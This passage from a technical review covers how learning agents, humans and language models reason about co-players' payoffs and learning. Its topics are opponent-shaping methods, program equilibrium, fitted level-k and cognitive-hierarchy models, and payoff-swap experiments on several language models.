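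Δθ¹ = δ · [∇₁V¹ + η · (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²].

The first term is the same as the naive learner's. The second term multiplies how much a change in the co-player's policy would help the agent by how the agent's policy changes the direction in which the co-player learns. V² depends on the co-player's payoffs, so the rule is not uncoupled.

The update is identical in games 1 and 2. Let p be the probability of T and q the probability of L. Row's value is V¹ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Column gets the same amount plus its bonus, so V² is V¹ + 2q in game 1 and V¹ + 2(1 − q) in game 2. The bonus doesn't depend on p, so ∇₁∇₂V² comes only from the shared part and equals 2 in both games. The bracket is therefore (2q − 1) + 2η(2p − 1) in both, and the update is zero when both players start at 50:50.

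A Row that simply anticipated Column's next step would do better here. It would predict that q will rise in game 1 and fall in game 2, and move towards T or B accordingly. Foerster and colleagues leave out the term that would produce this behaviour to isolate the shaping effect. They contrast LOLA with an earlier method by Zhang and Lesser, which predicts the co-player's update and learns a best response to it.

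LOLA's update depends on how Row's choice affects Column's incentives. Suppose Column earns 1 for matching Row in one game and 1 for mismatching in another, with Row's payoffs unchanged. At p = 0.75, q = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the naive term is zero in both games, but the shaping term is 0.1 in the first and −0.1 in the second. Because Row already favours T, it earns more when Column plays L more often. Playing T more often pushes Column towards L in the first game and away from L in the second.

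Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81 per cent and averaged −1.06. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. In separate pairings of a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

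The exact version of LOLA needs the co-player's policy parameters. In a variant, the agent estimates them by fitting a network to the co-player's observed moves. Both versions were tested in a grid game where taking the other player's coins hurts that player. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time with the true parameters and about 60 per cent with estimates. The variant still needs the co-player's rewards, because they appear in the formula that estimates the shaping term.

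LOLA's model of the co-player is also wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. The mistake resembles that of a level-k player who believes everyone else reasons exactly one level below them.

Later methods need less machinery. Advantage Alignment, which *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) attributes to Duque and colleagues, works with advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average in that situation. With one co-player, the agent replaces its own advantage A¹ by

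A¹ + βγ · (discounted sum of its own past advantages) · A²,

where A² is the co-player's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an action costs the agent 0.5 and gives the co-player 1, and βγ is 0.5. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the modified value is +0.5 and training reinforces the action. If they add up to −2, the value is −1.5 and training discourages it. The agent learns to help the co-player after things have gone well and to withhold help after they have gone badly. The rule still uses the co-player's payoffs, through A², but it makes no separate prediction of the co-player's next step.

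### Shaping without a model

Fictitious play is easy to manipulate, as a seventh game shows.

| Game 7 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

T strictly dominates B for Row. If Row always plays T, a Column player using fictitious play settles on L and Row earns 2 per round. If Row always plays B, Column settles on R and Row earns 3. Row can average close to 3.5 by playing B just often enough to keep Column on R.

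The best plan against this learner relies on a dominated action. Multiplying every payoff by a million doesn't change the plan, even though T then beats B by a million in every round. So D'Eon and colleagues' condition that an action with a large enough payoff lead must be the most likely one can't apply round by round to players who learn.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that can discover such plans by trial and error. It treats the co-player's learning as a second game, called the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the original game, the action is the agent's choice of policy for that episode, and the reward is what the agent earns in it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a meta-policy to maximise the agent's total reward over many episodes, while the co-player keeps learning between them. The method needs no formula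 for the co-player's update and no second derivatives.

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) distinguishes a version whose meta-policy observes every agent's policy parameters from one whose meta-policy observes only past play. According to *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), an agent that sees only past play can still observe the results of the co-player's learning from one episode to the next, which it needs to do to shape the co-player.

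The version of M-FOS that observes only play is uncoupled and has no explicit model of the co-player. It is independent learning on a longer timescale, with the co-player's learning process as part of the environment. Yet M-FOS agents trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, and two trained against each other learn to reciprocate. So the fact that an agent manipulates a learner doesn't prove that its designer built in a model of that learner. The meta-policy may have acquired a model during training, or it may have found a sequence of moves that happens to work on this kind of learner.

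### Reading the co-player's policy

Some agents don't have to infer the co-player's policy because they can read it. In 2004, Tennenholtz proposed games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing an action. One such program is FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014. It cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

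Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The programs can prove this conditional statement, and by Löb's theorem, whenever "if P is provable, then P is true" has a proof, P has one too. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

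Neural networks are hard to use as input to another policy because they have up to millions of parameters and many different settings produce the same behaviour. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, therefore write policies as source code and use a large language model to interpret them. The model reads the opponent's code, writes a response and revises it using error checks and the payoffs from test games. They report that this works in several coordination games and a food-gathering task. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the idea of using language models this way, and present their own work as an independent contribution.

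A test based on payoffs gives an odd result for FairBot. FairBot has more complete information about its co-player than any other agent considered here, but it doesn't use the co-player's payoffs, because an agent that knows what its co-player will do doesn't need to infer it from incentives. If those payoffs change and the co-player's code doesn't, FairBot's choice stays the same.

| Rule | What it uses about the co-player | Uses its payoffs directly? | Explicit prediction about it? |
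|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning, policy gradient, bandit no-regret | Nothing beyond its effect on own rewards | No | No |
| Fictitious play | Past actions | No | Yes, action frequencies |
| MIX | Its actions and observations, as training targets | No | Yes, learned |
| LOLA | Policy (known or estimated) and payoffs | Yes | Yes, its next learning step |
| Advantage Alignment | Its advantages | Yes | No |
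| M-FOS | Past play or policy parameters | No | No |
| FairBot | Source code | No | Yes, a proof about its action |

### The rule and the finished policy

These verdicts apply to the learning procedures and may not hold for the policies they produce. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each trained LOLA agent's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Once training stops, the agent no longer uses any information about the co-player's payoffs or learning. A programmer could write the same tit-for-tat policy by hand without using LOLA.

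A learning rule that assumes nothing about how co-players learn can still produce policies that adapt to their co-players and cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) used standard decentralised reinforcement learning to train sequence models, networks that process a whole history, against a varied set of co-players. The resulting policies adapted to each co-player within an episode, without changing their weights, and approached a best response. Co-players could therefore extort them by shaping this adaptation. When such agents trained together, the pressure to shape one another led to cooperation.

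A policy of this kind is itself a learning rule that runs inside the episode, so the same classification applies to it too. Its inputs limit what it can use, so if it never observes the co-player's rewards or payoffs, it is uncoupled within the episode, however well it adapts. But a policy that observes the co-player's actions could be doing something like either fictitious play or Q-learning, and you can't tell which from the training code.

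## Evidence from fitting models to recorded play

Often the only evidence about a player is a record of its choices. Behavioural game theorists fit level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to such records and interpret the fitted levels as the number of reasoning steps the players took. They developed the method for people, and researchers now apply it to language models too. The fitted models often predict play well, but the levels are much harder to interpret.

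### How a fit works

The analyst first chooses a level-0 rule, such as uniformly random play, and then estimates the share of players at each level and the precision λ. For any values of the shares and λ, the model gives a probability for every action in every game, so a computer can search for the values that best match the recorded choices. A flexible model can match those choices by memorising them, so the analyst tests the fitted model on games left out of the fit. If it predicts those well, the analyst takes the fitted shares as an estimate of how deeply the players reason.

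Different combinations of levels and precision can fit the same choices. Suppose 59 per cent of people in Row's position play T in game 1. If level-0 play is random, Rows at levels 0 and 1 choose T half the time. In the quantal level-k model, a level-2 Row chooses T with probability 0.68 if the precision λ is 1, and almost always if λ is very large. The 59 per cent therefore fits a population with half its members at level 2 and λ = 1, or one with only 18 per cent at level 2 and a very large λ. Data on Column's choices, or on the same game played at higher stakes, would help to distinguish the two.

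The analyst also has to start from a limited list of candidate rules, because infinitely many rules agree with any record of play in every recorded game and differ elsewhere (Kline, 2018, *An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games*). A fit can only compare the rules on the list, and it can go wrong if one of them is much more flexible than its label suggests.

### GameNet's surprising result

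In *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) introduced GameNet, a neural network that learns the level-0 rule from data instead of having it specified by hand. Its feature layers come first and take both players' payoff tables as input. Each layer combines the tables from the layer before, cell by cell, and can also use the largest entry in each row or column. This design works for games of any size, and reordering the actions reorders the predictions in the same way. The later action response layers work like a cognitive hierarchy with a separate precision for each step.

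Hartford and colleagues reported that GameNet predicted human choices significantly better than the best earlier model, which relied on features designed by experts. But the version that predicted best treated every player as level-0. One NeurIPS reviewer called it "unfortunate" that the action response layers did so little to reduce the error.

At face value, this result suggests that people don't reason about each other in steps. But the feature layers may have already learned to do this reasoning, leaving nothing for the later layers to add. D'Eon and colleagues prove that the feature layers can do it. In their construction, outlined in the first section, these layers compute a quantal best response to a maxmax co-player. A small game shows how.

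| Game 8 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 3 | 5, 8 |
| B | 4, 7 | 1, 0 |

All payoffs lie between 0 and 10 and differ by at least 1. Every layer replaces negative numbers with 0, and the first two also pass on Row's payoffs unchanged.

1. The first layer finds the most that Column could get from each of its actions, which is 7 from L and 8 from R.
2. The second layer subtracts the larger of these numbers, 8, from both and adds 1. This gives 0 for L and 1 for R, which marks R as Column's maxmax action. (If the smallest gap between payoffs were not 1, the layer would divide by it before adding 1.)
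3. The third layer adds 10 times the mark to Row's payoffs and then subtracts 10. In column R, Row's payoffs of 5 and 1 survive. In column L, 2 and 4 become −8 and −6, which the layer replaces with 0.
4. The output step adds up each row, which gives 5 for T and 1 for B, and applies the quantal formula with λ = 1. T gets a probability of 0.98.

If Column's payoff at (B, L) rises from 7 to 9, the mark moves to L. The rows then add up to 2 and 4, and the probability of T falls to 0.12, although Row's own payoffs have not changed. Every player could therefore be reasoning about the co-player even if the fit classifies them all as level-0.

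### A level-0 network with one score per outcome

To find out whether the data call for reasoning about the co-player, d'Eon and colleagues built ElementaryNet, whose level-0 part cannot do it. It first reduces the two payoffs at each outcome to a single score,

φ = θ₁ · own payoff + θ₂ · co-player's payoff,

and learns the coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ from data. Layers like GameNet's then turn the table of scores into probabilities. The construction above no longer works, because it needs Column's payoffs to find the column and Row's payoffs to respond to it. With only scores to work from, the same weights would pick the column with the highest score and then respond to the scores in it.

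The data came from 12 studies of people playing unrepeated two-player games, with 26,553 choices in 366 games. One study by Fudenberg and Liang supplied 200 of the games. D'Eon and colleagues trained the models on 60 per cent of the games, used another 20 per cent to choose settings such as the amount of regularisation, and tested on the remaining 20 per cent. They repeated this for 50 random splits. They compared models on the same split because the error depends heavily on which games are in the test set. Their baseline was a quantal cognitive hierarchy model with uniform level-0 play and Poisson-distributed levels, which has only two parameters.

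With Poisson levels added, the best ElementaryNet and the best GameNet had statistically indistinguishable errors, both far below the baseline's. ElementaryNet did significantly worse than the baseline when it had no levels. GameNet's extra flexibility is therefore unnecessary once the levels represent strategic reasoning, and a purely nonstrategic network like ElementaryNet can't replace those levels.

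D'Eon and colleagues fairly conclude that iterative reasoning is a good model of their subjects' behaviour, but the comparison doesn't rule out every alternative. The two-step player from the section on the formal test discards dominated actions and then follows the welfare rule, without ever predicting Column's move. No average of elementary rules can reproduce that player either, so a population of such players could also make ElementaryNet without levels fit badly. The result shows that people combine some response to the co-player's payoffs with some concern for their own, in a way that a mixture of one-score rules can't match.

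### How many players are at level-0?

The fitted share of level-0 players depended on the level-0 rule. It was 33 per cent in the baseline and over 70 per cent in the models built on ElementaryNet. If levels follow a Poisson distribution, the average level fell from about 1.1 to less than 0.4. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a similar shift in 2019, from 30 to 60 per cent, when they replaced uniform level-0 play with simple hand-made rules.

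This is probably because uniform players ignore payoffs. If someone picks the row with the highest possible payoff, a model with uniform level-0 play can only explain the choice as noisy strategic reasoning, while a richer level-0 rule explains it directly.

Yet the level-0 players in these models do respond to the co-player's payoffs. When d'Eon and colleagues let the level-0 network see only the player's own payoffs, the error rose most of the way back to the baseline's. Four fixed scores (the player's own payoff, the co-player's payoff, their sum and their difference) gave a much lower error, though not as low as one learned score. In these models, most of the population reacts to the co-player's payoffs without predicting what the co-player will do.

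The number of levels had little effect on accuracy. Models that allowed levels up to 1 or up to 3 predicted as well as the Poisson model, and the model that allowed levels up to 2 was slightly less accurate. Because accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily as levels were added, these differences are weak evidence of how deeply people reason.

In an earlier version of their paper, d'Eon and colleagues used 250 splits and somewhat different networks. The main results were the same, but GameNet improved with added levels, unlike in 2016, and ElementaryNet did substantially worse with two or three levels than with one. They also rescaled the payoffs so that every game had the same mean and variance. This makes studies from different decades comparable, but it removes differences in stakes between games that could have helped to separate quantal level-2 players from mixtures of nonstrategic rules.

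### A check against a known answer

Nobody knows how many steps of reasoning the subjects really took, so no experiment can compare the fitted levels with the truth. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, tested models on a related quantity whose true value they knew. In their main treatment, 185 people each played 24 random three-by-three games, seeing only the total payoffs. The researchers then split every payoff into v · x + p, where x is an amount of some good, v is the value of one unit and p is a payment in money. They chose v themselves and tested how well each model could recover it from the players' choices.

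The rich level-0 rule is a weighted mixture of maxmax, maxmin, the fairness rule, the welfare rule and random choice. Each rule except random choice responds quantally to its criterion. The table gives the average error as a fraction of v. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes a quantal best response to how the others actually play, so players have no levels.

| Model | v = 5 | v = 20 | v = 80 |
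|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 10.41 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, uniform level-0 | 1.93 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Rich level-0 only | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Quantal response equilibrium with rich level-0 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, rich level-0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding a strategic part to the rich level-0 rule roughly halves the error, but whether that part is a hierarchy or an equilibrium matters much less. Chui and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Their data therefore support the claim that people respond in some way to the moves they expect from other players, but are weak evidence that people reason in levels.

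The estimated share of nonstrategic players also depends on the strategic part of the model. In the randomly generated games, the hierarchy's fitted average level of 0.28 to 0.50 puts about 61 to 75 per cent of players at level-0. The equilibrium version classed only 42 to 58 per cent as nonstrategic, with the same level-0 rule and the same choices. These figures do not independently support ElementaryNet's 70 per cent, because d'Eon and colleagues included the main treatment in their data.

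### Depth or noise

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with different results. The data are 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games, counting each game once for each role. Each person played 20 games, each with a new opponent, and got no feedback until the end. This made it hard to learn from experience, so the choices reflect how people approach an unfamiliar game.

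Zhu and colleagues scored each model by its completeness, which compares it with an unrestricted neural network trained on the same data. Completeness is the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that the model achieves. Nash equilibrium reached 22 per cent, and a level-1 model with noise and risk aversion reached 82 per cent. They then kept every player at level 2 but let a neural network set two precisions for each game, one for the player's own choices and one for the choices the player expects from the opponent. This model reached 96 per cent. Letting the mixture of levels vary between games as well raised completeness only to 97 per cent.

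So a model in which everybody is at level 2 can come close to the best available prediction, while the ElementaryNet models predict well with over 70 per cent of players at level 0. The two studies used different games and measures of fit, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But one made the level-0 rule flexible and the other made the noise flexible, and each got a good fit with a very different account of how people think. D'Eon and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, which would be a useful test of how much of either account still holds when both parts are flexible.

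In the second model, even a level-2 player can behave much like a level-1 player if it expects the opponent's choices to be noisy. The average precision was 9.28 for a player's own choices and 1.09 for the choices it expected from the opponent, so players acted as if they thought others were far noisier than themselves. If the expected precision fell to zero, a level-2 player would predict random moves from the opponent and behave exactly like a level-1 player.

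Zhu and colleagues also looked for evidence beyond people's choices. They built an index of each game's complexity from the features associated with noisier play, such as the number of reasoning steps needed to reach equilibrium. People took longer over games with a higher index (correlation 0.21). In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 people, the index had a correlation of 0.23 with response time and 0.24 with how unsure people said they were. These correlations are weak, but the model had not been fitted to predict response times or stated uncertainty. They support the idea that some games are harder to think through, but they don't show how many steps of reasoning anyone took.

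### Reading one player's level

A population's average level is easier to estimate than a particular player's level. Chui and colleagues tried to estimate individual levels by selecting games in which players at successive levels act differently. They still found this infeasible at realistic values of λ, because people's choices were too noisy.

Kline identifies two further difficulties. First, under rules based on deleting dominated actions, a player who takes no deletion steps may choose any action, and a player who takes one step may choose any undominated action, so an undominated action fits both. Second, people may switch rules. In a single game, a population in which half the people always use rule A and half always use rule B looks the same as one in which everyone tosses a coin to choose between them. Distinguishing the two populations requires data from several games played by the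 same person.

Kline applied his model to an experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford in which pairs of people played guessing games. The most common type, about 44 per cent of the subjects, took no steps of deletion about 49 per cent of the time, one step about 31 per cent of the time, and otherwise used level-k rules or played the Nash equilibrium. Calling these subjects "level-1" would describe only a small part of their behaviour.

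The problem is worse for a policy trained in one game, because its record covers a single payoff table. If the game has two actions per player, players at three different levels can't all choose different actions, however many rounds the policy has played. A level-2 label for such a policy may mean only that its usual action happens to be the one a level-2 player would choose.

### Language models

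Language models are easier to test in this way because they can read the payoffs of many games. *CHBench* (2025) fits level-k and Poisson cognitive hierarchy models to their choices, treating each language model as a mixture of four levels, from 0 to 3. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, report that the fit stopped improving at four levels. They also cite Kader and Lee, who gave language models the guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford and estimated a depth of about 3 for models tuned for reasoning, compared with less than 2 for people. Given Kline's results for the same games, the human figure is better read as an average over several rules than as a typical person's level.

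A comparison like this also assumes that the language model is working out the answer rather than recalling it. Decades of published research cover famous games and their solutions, and that research is probably in the training data. A model trained on text saying that good players in the guessing game choose low numbers can appear to reason several levels deep without doing any of that reasoning. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Nie and colleagues in which performance dropped dramatically when unfamiliar payoff tables replaced the named games.

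*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) puts forward the hypothesis that language model agents choose a level once and keep it throughout a game. If so, their contributions would not decline over many rounds as people's do, because the agents would not revise their beliefs about the other players. Steady contributions alone would be weak evidence for this hypothesis, since an agent that revised its beliefs but also cared about the group's total payoff might keep contributing too.

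Zhang and Sarkar designed their games to deal with both recall and ambiguous levels. In these games, every level up to some maximum must choose a different action. A simple bargaining game doesn't meet this requirement. Two players each claim items from a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some set of items, a level-1 player claims the rest, and a level-2 player claims the same set as the level-0 player, so levels 0 and 2 are indistinguishable.

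Their main new game, Ring 11–20, has five players in a ring who each ask for a number from 1 to 20. Players receive the number they ask for, plus a bonus of 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's. A level-0 player asks for 20, and levels 1 to 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A level-10 player asks for 20 again. The researchers also adapted three known games so that levels 0 to 10 all play differently.

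Four language models played against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers were at levels 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level of reasoning. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, generated by quantal best response. The table gives the percentage of answers at exactly the right level, first with the description and then with past moves at the highest precision (λ = 10, with payoffs rescaled from 0 to 1).

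| Language model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

The high scores with a description show that these models can carry out up to ten steps when told how deep the opponent is. They don't show how many steps the models would take unprompted, which is what a fitted level is supposed to measure. Beyond level 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one step short, though the individual best responses it wrote out were generally correct. A fit to its actions alone would have given it a lower level without revealing that it had miscounted the steps.

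The low scores with past moves are harder to interpret, because the scoring ignores the noise in those moves. In the Nash demand game, two players each ask for a number from 1 to 20. If the requests add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the player with the lower request gets 80 per cent of it and the other gets nothing. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19 and a level-2 player for 18, so the answer marked correct against a level-1 opponent is 18. But at λ = 10 this opponent asks for 19 only about 41 per cent of the time, and nearly all its other requests are lower. Against this opponent, asking for 18 earns 5.9 on average, while asking for 15 earns 10.5. A language model that allowed for the noise would therefore earn more in the game but be marked wrong.

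The modified 11–20 game has the same problem at its last level. Players ask for a number from 50 to 70 and receive it, with a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent and 8 for asking for 1 less. Against a level-9 opponent, who aims for 52, the answer scored as correct is 50. In 64 of 80 trials the language models asked for 70, the level-0 action, although the beliefs they stated about the opponent were almost exactly right. Zhang and Sarkar treat this as a fallback to a default. However, the opponent's moves are noisy and are 52 only about 76 per cent of the time, so asking for 50 yields about 68.3 on average, less than the 70 the models could get for certain. Asking for 70 may therefore have been a sensible response to the opponent's record.

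A model can give a correct answer without working through the steps. In the modified 11–20 game, the right request falls by 2 with each level, so a model could subtract 2 repeatedly without comparing any payoffs. The jumps in Ring 11–20 were meant to prevent this shortcut. With the opponent's level described, all four models scored lower in Ring 11–20 than in the modified 11–20 game, but three still chose the right action in 71 to 87 per cent of trials. Repeated subtraction therefore can't account for most of their success.

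## Evidence from changing the other player's payoffs

An experimenter can measure other responsiveness by keeping a player's own payoffs fixed, changing only the co-player's, and seeing whether the player's choices change. This doesn't require a level-0 rule, an estimate of λ or a list of candidate models. The experimenter can choose the games, whereas an analyst who fits models to recorded play is limited to the games in the record.

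### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, changed other players' payoffs to measure how many steps people reason about one another. In her ring games, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the action of the next player in the ring.

In a simplified ring of four players, players 1, 2 and 3 each earn 1 for choosing the same action as the next player and 0 otherwise. Player 4 earns 2 for L and 0 for R in ring A, and the reverse in ring B, whatever player 1 does. Only player 4's payoffs differ between the rings.

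Player 4 only has to look at their own payoffs to switch from L to R. Player 3 has the same payoffs in both rings, so they have no reason to switch unless they expect player 4 to follow player 4's incentives. Player 2 has to expect player 3 to reason this way, and player 1 needs one more step of reasoning. If the same person plays all four positions in both rings, the position furthest from player 4 where they still switch shows how many steps of reasoning they use.

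The design assumes that people who reason only a certain number of steps ignore payoffs further round the ring than those steps reach, which Kneeland calls an exclusion restriction. They may choose any action in ring A, as long as they choose the same one in ring B. This is a much weaker assumption than a fixed level-0 rule.

In Kneeland's data, 93 per cent of subjects were rational, 71 per cent were rational and believed that others were, 44 per cent also held second-order beliefs about rationality, and 22 per cent held beliefs of at least the third order. So about 22 per cent (93 minus 71) were rational but considered only their own payoffs, while 71 per cent took the incentives of at least the next player into account.

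A ring doesn't automatically rule out people who care about the total payoff. In the simplified ring, the largest possible sum is 5, and it requires everybody to choose player 4's better action. A player who follows the welfare rule, aiming for the outcome with the largest sum, therefore switches at all four positions, as the deepest reasoner does. An altruist who considered how their own action affects player 4 would not switch at position 3, because player 3's action has no effect on player 4's payoff.

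### Which payoffs people look up

A player can't respond to payoffs they haven't seen, so some experimenters have hidden the numbers that define a game and made subjects uncover them one at a time. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta did this with normal-form games in 2001, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford did it with two-player guessing games in 2006.

Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016) reused the 2006 games in *Who is Strategic?*. One of these games shows what a player at each level has to look up. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and tries to guess as close as possible to their own target times the other player's guess. Player 1 may guess from 100 to 900 and has a target of 0.5. Player 2 may guess from 100 to 500 and has a target of 1.5.

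A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to guess 300 on average, and so guesses 150. Calculating this guess requires player 1's target and player 2's limits. A level-2 player 1 also needs player 2's target and player 1's own limits. This player 1 assumes that player 2 expects an average guess of 500 from player 1, aims for 1.5 × 500 = 750, and is held to player 2's upper limit, which is also 500. The level-2 guess is therefore 250. If player 2's target falls to 0.7, only player 2's payoffs change. The level-1 guess stays at 150, but the level-2 guess falls to 175.

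A subject who never uncovers player 2's target can't be working out the level-2 guess, even if some of their guesses happen to match it. Uncovering the target is weaker evidence that a subject is working out that guess, because people may look at a number and then not use it. Fragiadakis and colleagues also warn that hiding the numbers may change how subjects think. Having to uncover the other player's target could prompt someone to consider it.

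### Playing against one's past self

Fragiadakis and colleagues changed the task instead of the payoffs to test whether people who look like level-k players respond to beliefs or only follow a rule of thumb that gives the same numbers.

First, 150 Stanford students each played 20 guessing games without feedback. For 45 of them, at least eight guesses almost exactly matched those of a single known type. The types were levels 1 to 3, equilibrium play, and two rules under which a player deletes dominated guesses and then responds to a random opponent.

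Subjects did not expect the second phase. One group had to repeat their own earlier guesses without seeing them. Another group, also without seeing their earlier guesses, took the other player's role against a computer that repeated those guesses. To do well against the computer, a subject had to reconstruct each old guess and best respond to it. The table gives the percentage who succeeded in at least eight of the 20 games.

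| First-phase guesses | Repeated own guesses | Best responded to own guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted a known type | 72% of 18 people | 81% of 26 people |
| Fitted no known type | 40% of 45 people | 20% of 50 people |

People who fitted a known type found best responding no harder than repeating. The others found it much harder, which suggests that many of those who had a rule were using a rule of thumb. Two controls support this reading. When subjects could see the guess they had to respond to, all but 5 of 600 responses were correct, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. Of 20 people who had earlier responded to random guesses, none could recall eight or more of their own answers, so good memory is unlikely to explain success.

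The result is good evidence that level-k types can reason about an opponent once they know exactly who it is. It is weaker evidence that they did so in the first phase, since somebody could start with a rule of thumb and still see how to exploit it later. This doubt applies mainly to the level-1 players, because the formal definition counts them as nonstrategic. Five of the nine level-1 players succeeded, compared with all six at levels 2 and 3, but the samples are too small to establish a difference.

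### Payoff swaps with language models

Language models can be given new payoffs directly, so this test doesn't require retraining them. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which only one of Row's prizes varies. The payoffs below are multiples of a hypothetical base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
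| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

For a model playing Column, raising k from 2 to 4 or 8 is a payoff swap. Column's own payoffs stay the same, but Row has more reason to play Top. In equilibrium, Column plays Left with probability 1/k, which is 50 per cent when k is 2, 25 per cent when k is 4 and 12.5 per cent when k is 8.

Foster used 12 combinations of action letters and listing order, and collected 360 answers for each role and value of k from each commercial model and 1,440 from each open-weight one. At k = 2 the game stays the same if both players' actions swap names, so balancing the letters and order puts every model's share of Left near 50 per cent. With reasoning switched on, GPT-6 Luna's share fell to 33.6 per cent at k = 4 and 23.1 per cent at k = 8. The shares for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 fell at k = 4 and then moved by less than three points between k =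 4 and k = 8. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's share hardly changed, at 47.4 per cent for k = 4 and 46.9 per cent for k = 8.

A level-2 Column would produce a drop followed by a plateau. A level-1 Row expects Left and Right equally often, so it values Top at (k + 1)/2 and Bottom at 1.5. It is indifferent at k = 2 and plays Top at k = 4 and k = 8. A level-2 Column expects this, so it plays Right at both of those values.

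The welfare rule can't explain the drop, because for k above 2 the largest total payoff is at (Top, Left), so a Column following the rule would play Left more often. Foster read a sample of the models' written reasoning and found some answers that used this rule. In all the sampled replies from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and all of Haiku's as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then chose a single action. Models that chose Right as Column cited its larger equilibrium weight, and those that chose Left cited joint earnings.

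Envy could also explain this behaviour, since a Column that disliked earning far less than Row would avoid Left as k rises. A further control could add the same large amount to Row's payoff whenever Column plays Right. Row's incentives would stay the same, but an envious Column would prefer Left.

Nemotron's result shows why the order in which actions are listed matters. As Column, it chose the first-listed action 95.5 per cent of the time, so its flat response to changes in Row's payoffs is weak evidence of how it treats Row's incentives. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also reports consistent preferences for particular action letters in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

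### All the two-by-two games

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, tested four open-weight models on every two-by-two game in which each player ranks the four outcomes without ties. There are 144 such games if renaming actions doesn't count as a difference. A player's own payoffs can form six patterns, and each occurs with all 24 possible rankings for the co-player, so the set contains many pairs of games that differ only in the co-player's payoffs. In half the games, the player has a dominant action and can ignore the co-player. In 36 of the other 72, only the co-player has a dominant action, as in games 1 and 2.

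Ferraz and colleagues fitted a quantal level-k model rather than reporting how often choices changed between matched games. They found average levels near 1 for Qwen2.5-72B, its instruction-tuned version and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and human players were in the same range. GPT-OSS-120B, the only one of the four models to reason in writing before answering, averaged 2.07.

A level-1 player ignores the co-player's payoffs, so an average level of 1 suggests that the first three models barely responded to them. But equal shares of level-0 and level-2 play would give the same average, and that mix would respond to the co-player's payoffs. Counting switches within each of the six patterns in the same data would distinguish the two explanations. These three models are also older, and Foster's newer models did respond when they could reason first.

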